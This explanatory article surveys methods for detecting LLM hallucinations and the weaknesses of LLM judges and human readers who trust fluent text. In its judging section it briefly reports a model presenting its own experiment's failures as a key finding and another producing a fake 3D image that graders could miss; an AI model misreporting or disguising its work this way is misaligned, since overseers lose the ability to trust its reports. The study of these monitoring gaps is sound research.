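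To get training labels, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked which entities it could support. The simplest probe scores each token from its hidden state, and an entity's score is the highest of its tokens' scores. This helps because the error may be in only one token, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002".

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, this second probe caught 72% of the invented ones.

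If 20 of every 100 entities are invented, the probe will flag about 14 of them and 8 genuine ones, so more than a third of its flags will be wrong. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers planted known mistakes in text from Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama partway through an answer and make it say it didn't know. Without this filter, the model attempted about 80% of short factual questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Using the filter to reduce errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical.

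It's unclear whether the probe detects falsehood or just unfamiliarity. A probe trained on one model worked almost as well when that model read text another model had written, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the usual value, so it can't depend much on how the writing model came up with a name. It may instead detect whether the reading model recognises the name in that context. But the same kind of probe had an AUROC of about 0.87 on maths problems, which usually have no names to recognise, so familiarity probably isn't all it detects.

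A false link between two real things is harder to catch because it contains no invented entity. An example is the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. The labelling system sometimes marked the whole phrase as false in such cases, which may have taught the probe to catch some of them. Obeso and colleagues still name these errors as the main gap in their approach.

A more flexible probe might help. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the usual weighted sum with a small neural network and reports better detection. Such a network can find patterns that a weighted sum misses, but only if the hidden states differ between true and false claims.

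### Confident errors despite knowing the answer

A model can also be wrong with high certainty about something it usually gets right. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right in all six attempts. They then asked the same question with a different, harmless introduction.

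Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Across models, datasets and types of introduction, about 4% to 14% of the answers a model had known became wrong.

Simhi and colleagues next checked how certain the models were when they made these errors. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. The models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of the errors, depending on the model, questions and measure. By semantic entropy, Mistral's chat version was highly certain in 23% of its errors on one set of questions and 31% on another.

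A familiarity filter would probably pass these errors, because the model has learned enough about the subject to answer correctly at other times. Filters based on certainty also passed many of them. They did well on errors in general but much worse on the confident ones, partly because the researchers had selected those errors for their high certainty. Even so, a certainty filter can perform well on average and still rarely catch a particular group of errors.

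Probes on hidden states lost much less of their accuracy on these errors. The study that found poor results for associated hallucinations tested a different situation. The models in *HACK* had shown they could produce the right answer, so their hidden states may have contained traces of it even when they gave a wrong one. A model that has only learned to associate Obama with Chicago may have no competing answer for a probe to find.

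Training the probe on more examples of confident errors improved it further, but many errors still got through. The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters and are now fairly old, so the percentages may differ for current models.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers can train the model itself to decline questions it would get wrong, instead of adding a separate filter. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, it also began refusing some that it had answered correctly. In a separate experiment, they used questions that had led to associated hallucinations. Each experiment included 1,000 questions for the model to refuse and 1,000 for it to keep answering correctly. The table shows how often each trained model refused new questions.

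| Trained to refuse | Unassociated errors | Associated errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated errors | 23.5% | 33% | Not reported |

After training on unassociated errors, the model refused more often, but at almost the same rate for associated errors and correct answers. Training directly on associated errors barely helped, raising the refusal rate for those errors to only 33%.

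If the refusal rates in the first row applied to LLaMA's original answers, the error rate among the answers it still gave would fall from 71.5% to about 49%. The model would also refuse more than 1,000 of the 3,506 questions it had answered correctly. These estimates assume that the training changes only whether the model answers, not what it says.

### Cost, coverage and blind spots

| Method | Cost | What it can catch | Blind spots |
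|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity probe on the question | One pass through the model, before it answers | Guesses about unknown people and things | False claims about familiar subjects; it also blocks good answers about new ones |
| Distance from ordinary texts | One pass and a set of texts for comparison | Inputs unlike those texts | Unusual texts that lie close to the average |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers, plus a comparison of their meanings | Answers that change between attempts | Errors the model repeats |
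| Probe on the answer | Little extra computing, but expensive training labels | Invented names, dates and citations | False links between real things |
| Refusal training | One extra round of training | Guesses about unknown people | Associated hallucinations; the model also refuses many questions it can answer |

Combining filters helps only if they miss different errors. If two filters each miss 40% of errors, 16% get past both when their misses are independent, but 40% do when they miss the same errors. Familiarity probes and semantic entropy seem to miss some of the same important errors, because a strong but false association can make a model give the same wrong answer every time. Adding semantic entropy to a familiarity filter may therefore help less than their separate scores suggest.

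Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against an outside source, which avoids that shared weakness. If the system uses familiarity only to decide which names to look up, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary search instead of the loss of a correct answer. However, the system will never check its answers about familiar names, such as where Obama was born.

### When to recalibrate

A familiarity score is of little use as a filter until someone has compared it with how often the model answers correctly. The probe in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* estimates the chance that a name is real, which can be very different from the chance that the model will answer correctly. When Brzezinka used the probe's scores to predict whether answers would be wrong, the predictions were off by 0.41 to 0.64 on average, depending on the model.

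The usual correction fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to a set of answers that someone has checked:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × *s* + *b*))

Here *s* is the original score in log odds. If the probe gives a name a 90% chance of being real, *s* is 2.2. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −2.5, the chance of a correct answer is 20%.

After this correction, the average error was at most 0.063. But most of the models' answers were wrong, so giving every answer the same low chance of being correct would have done just as well. The correction can make a filter's percentages more accurate, but it doesn't change the order of the scores as long as *a* is positive. If a false claim about Obama scored higher than a true one before the correction, it will still score higher afterward.

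A filter needs recalibrating when the questions change, even if the model doesn't. Suppose it blocks 90% of wrong answers and passes 90% of correct ones. If half of the model's answers are wrong, 10% of those that pass will be wrong. If users start asking harder questions and 80% of the answers are wrong, 31% of those that pass will be wrong. Answer length can matter too. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so they would need retraining for long answers, not just recalibrating.

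Any update to the model is another reason to retest the filter. Learning new facts can disrupt a model's judgement of what it knows, and further training can change the directions that probes rely on. A new refusal policy also changes which answers reach the filter.

To notice any of this, the overseer has to check a random sample of the answers that pass the filter. Checking only the blocked answers would reveal correct answers lost on new subjects, but none of the errors on familiar subjects. A sample of 200 is enough to estimate an error rate of 29% to within about 6 percentage points.

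## Model judges and human readers who trust familiar text

Checking a sample of answers helps only if the checker can tell good answers from bad ones. Developers often use another language model, called a judge, to pick the better of two answers or to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. Some answers will look more familiar than others to the judge or to a human reader, whether or not they are better.

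### Preferring unsurprising text

A model usually gives its own answers a low perplexity because it built them from tokens it assigned high probability. A judge that favours unsurprising text will therefore tend to favour its own answers, even if it can't identify them as its own.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight models as judges. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people had compared answers from two models and voted for one. Each judge saw the same two answers in both orders, with no label showing which model wrote them. The researchers calculated

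bias = (agreement with people who preferred the judge's own answer) − (agreement with people who preferred the other answer)

GPT-4 had the highest bias score. It agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 human votes for its own answers (94.5%) but only 118 of the 278 votes against them (42.4%), a difference of 0.52. When one user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4's answer began with an explanation that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5's just gave the list. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 picked its own answer.

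A fair judge can get a high bias score, because people sometimes vote for the worse answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people choose wrongly 10% of the time. They will vote against GPT-4 in 140 pairs, but its answer will be better in 95 of those. A perfect judge would agree with only 45 of the 140 votes and get a bias score of about 0.67.

Wataoka and colleagues then compared each judge's choices with the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the six open models were more likely to choose an answer the lower its perplexity for that model, and in four of them this tendency was clearly stronger than in people. At the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This suggests that low perplexity, rather than authorship, caused much of the self-preference.

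They couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. The models are also old now. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even at the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. The judge may still have been favouring familiar text, since perplexity is only one measure of familiarity.

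Another explanation is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* and found that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries much better than two weaker models recognised theirs. The two explanations are hard to separate, because low perplexity could be how a model recognises its own text.

### Holding quality fixed

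As *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out, a model may rate its own answers highly partly because they are better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge marked them as passed:

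self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

If a judge passes 6% of its own failures and 3% of other models' failures, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows some of the results for 5,685 code tests.

| Judge | Verdicts that were correct | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
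| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. A judge that passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' has a ratio of 20, so a high ratio can come from a small number of errors. On instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios were much lower, from 0.98 to 1.47, and were reliably above 1 for only two of the twelve judges.

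Another possible cause, besides favouring familiar text, is that the judge repeats its own mistakes. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when it writes the code, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges the code, and so pass incorrect code. It would be less likely to share another model's misreading. With either cause, the judge is least reliable on the answers it would have given itself.

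Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a group of judges. But Llama 4 Maverick was harder on its own answers than on those of other models.

In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). However, Pierrick Bougault found little or no self-preference when four models reviewed corrections to their own text, according to PulseAugur's *Study finds no self-preference bias in LLM text revision*. When the models rejected a valid correction, they almost always cited a flaw in it. That may not have been the real reason, but the result suggests that self-preference depends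 on the task.

Models can also favour AI-written text over human writing. *AI Research Briefs* describes a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues in which GPT-4 chose AI-written product descriptions over human-written ones 87% to 88% of the time, and AI-written abstracts of scientific papers 77% of the time. Some of the AI-written versions may simply have been better.

The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and compared them with human work of known quality. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the employee standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

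This rules out the explanation that the models' work was better, but it doesn't show that familiarity caused the preference. The models may have lacked the judgement to see what was wrong with their work, since a judge is unlikely to mark down mistakes it would make itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a chart that a human designer kept simple. GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

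### Why repeated statements seem true

People have a similar weakness. Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in a word, picture or statement. Repetition, clear print and rhyme all increase it. Fluency may explain the illusory truth effect, in which repeated statements seem truer, much as Sebastian Weisdorf's name came to seem famous after people had read it.

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes the classic 1977 experiment. Participants heard forty statements and rated how likely each was to be true. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as one that dated the founding of the People's Republic of China to 1947 instead of 1949. In a later session they heard twenty of them again, mixed with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated statements as more likely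 to be true.

That result alone doesn't show that fluency is responsible, because someone may remember hearing a statement before and reasonably take this as a second source for it. But the effect also occurs when people don't recognise the statement. In a 1992 experiment, participants learned that everything a man said was true and everything a woman said was false, or the reverse. They were later more likely to believe statements from the false source than new ones, so they must have forgotten the source while the statements still seemed familiar.

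Making a statement easier to process, without repeating it, has a similar effect. People were more likely to believe statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the text contrasted strongly with the background. They also found a saying more convincing when it rhymed.

### When people know better

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* that repetition made people more likely to believe statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, even when they knew the right answer. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition would sway people only when they didn't know the answer.

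Fazio and colleagues compared two explanations. In one, people first search their memory and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, fluency comes first, and people consult what they know only if the statement doesn't feel fluent. Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant fact, F the chance that they rely on fluency, and G the chance that they guess "true". The chance that they call a false statement true is then

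knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. If knowledge comes first, belief in the false statement rises from 11% to 13%. If fluency comes first, it rises from 19% to 37%. The explanations therefore differ most for statements that people know to be false.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges the conclusion, based on data from 2015, that the fluency-first explanation fits better. The original knowledge-first model could not separate fluency from guessing. It also assumed that people retrieve what they know equally well for true and false statements, though a false statement may be a worse reminder of the relevant fact. After the researchers changed both features, neither explanation clearly fitted the existing data better. They then ran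 two experiments with 324 people in total, using some obviously false statements, and the results strongly favoured the knowledge-first explanation.

The newer study is compatible with the finding that repetition can sway people who know better. But it is evidence that this happens when they fail to retrieve what they know, rather than because fluency overrides that knowledge.

### Judging a model by its earlier answers

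Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot can often judge it only by its earlier answers. If it solved a hard physics problem, they may expect it to do a simple sum. That would be a sensible inference about a person, because people who can do university physics can almost always add.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people a question and whether it had been answered correctly, then asked how this changed their expectations about another question. They collected nearly 19,000 examples across 79 tasks. People's inferences followed consistent patterns, which the researchers could predict from the text of the two questions.

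The researchers then worked out how models would perform on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than smaller ones. A capable model's correct answers can lead people to trust it on other questions that it gets wrong, whereas people have less reason to trust a weak model at all. A model can therefore improve on average and still become riskier for people who judge it by a few good answers.

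Dreyfuss and Raux, in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), found that people judge AI by what is difficult for humans, so they infer too much from its failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks humans find hard. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers damaged users' trust more when they were less like what a person might have said. Users may therefore lose too little trust in a chatbot when its errors look human.

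People also misjudge individual answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal confidence with the confidence of people who read its answer and explanation. Readers overestimated how often the model was right, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's did. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

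The explanations didn't show how confident the model was in each answer. It might give one answer a probability of 0.95 and another 0.5, then explain both in equally assured prose. The experiments didn't measure fluency directly, so longer explanations may have persuaded readers for another reason, such as seeming to reflect more effort.

### When fluency is good evidence

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are often justified in trusting fluency. Their standard is modest, since it requires only that people who use fluency as a cue are right more often than chance. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a fluent statement is true:

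P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They consider only statements a person has encountered before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. The formula then reduces to P(true), so a fluent statement is probably true if most statements the person has encountered are true.

They give several reasons to expect this. There is only one correct height for the Great Pyramid but many possible wrong ones, so the correct figure should come up more often than any particular mistake. People also usually try to say what they believe, and studies of encyclopaedias have found few errors in them.

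This defence is weaker than it looks, because fluency helps to tell true statements from false ones only if the true ones feel fluent more often. If both are equally fluent, fluency is only evidence that a statement comes from a mostly reliable collection, and someone who believed everything in that collection would be right just as often.

The probability that a fluent statement is true depends heavily on where the statement comes from. As an invented example, suppose 80% of the statements in someone's ordinary reading are true, and 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones feel fluent. The probability that a fluent statement is true is then (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 89%. The table compares this probability with those for three other sources.

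| Source | Statements that are true | True ones that feel fluent | False ones that feel fluent | Chance that a fluent statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 80% | 60% | 30% | 89% |
| Chatbot, easy questions | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Chatbot, hard questions | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Often-repeated rumours | 30% | 40% | 80% | 18% |

The chatbot writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, so its fluency doesn't help a reader judge whether an answer is true. If the reader moves from easy questions to hard ones, the answers feel just as fluent but most of them are false. A model judge grading its own answers has much the same problem, because it assigns high probability to both the right and the wrong ones. With the rumours, fluency is a sign that a statement is false.

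People can learn to distrust fluency, the ease with which a statement is processed. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, some participants saw training statements in which the easily read ones were always false. They were later less likely to believe fluent statements, even when the fluency came from repetition instead of clear print. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make information seem more fake. Both results fit the view that people learn what fluency signifies from their surroundings. But to learn this about a chatbot, users would need to find out which of its fluent answers were wrong, and most rarely check.

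### Hiding authorship, adding references and checking the work

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't remove self-preference. Several of the judges Wataoka and colleagues tested favoured their own answers even though none were labelled. Hiding the author can't help if the judge is responding to the wording. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight when an answer is unsurprising to it, but they didn't test this.

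How a judge gives its verdict matters more. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two answers side by side than when they checked one answer against separate criteria. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced but didn't eliminate self-preference, without lowering accuracy. The judges' quality mattered more than their variety. Dropping criteria that judges often disagreed on also helped, but having a judge reason for longer did not.

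As with combined filters, a vote works less well if the judges make the same mistakes. A panel of models trained on much the same text could unanimously accept a familiar falsehood.

A reference answer lets the judge check each answer against it instead of relying only on how plausible the answer looks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports a small test on maths questions in which GPT-4 judged 14 of 20 cases wrongly with an ordinary prompt, but only 3 when it first solved the problem separately and used its solution as the reference. This method works only when the judge can solve the problem. If it can't, the reference will be wrong, and the judge may mark a correct answer wrong for disagreeing with it.

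Running code or checking a proof by computer avoids this weakness, but other work is harder to check. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D image by GPT-5.5 that a judge could detect only by opening the project file and inspecting the shapes. A judge that can't use the software reliably has to rely on the image. The same page cites OpenAI's finding that its automated grader for professional work agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

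Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues reworded a model's explanations to express doubt in line with its internal confidence. Human readers' confidence became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This rewording would help little when the model is confident but wrong.

Readers can also protect themselves by judging a claim when they first read it. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, had people rate the accuracy of statements on first reading. Repeating false statements then didn't make them seem truer, as long as people knew enough to spot the error. Someone who doesn't know where Obama was born, for example, would still have to look it up.
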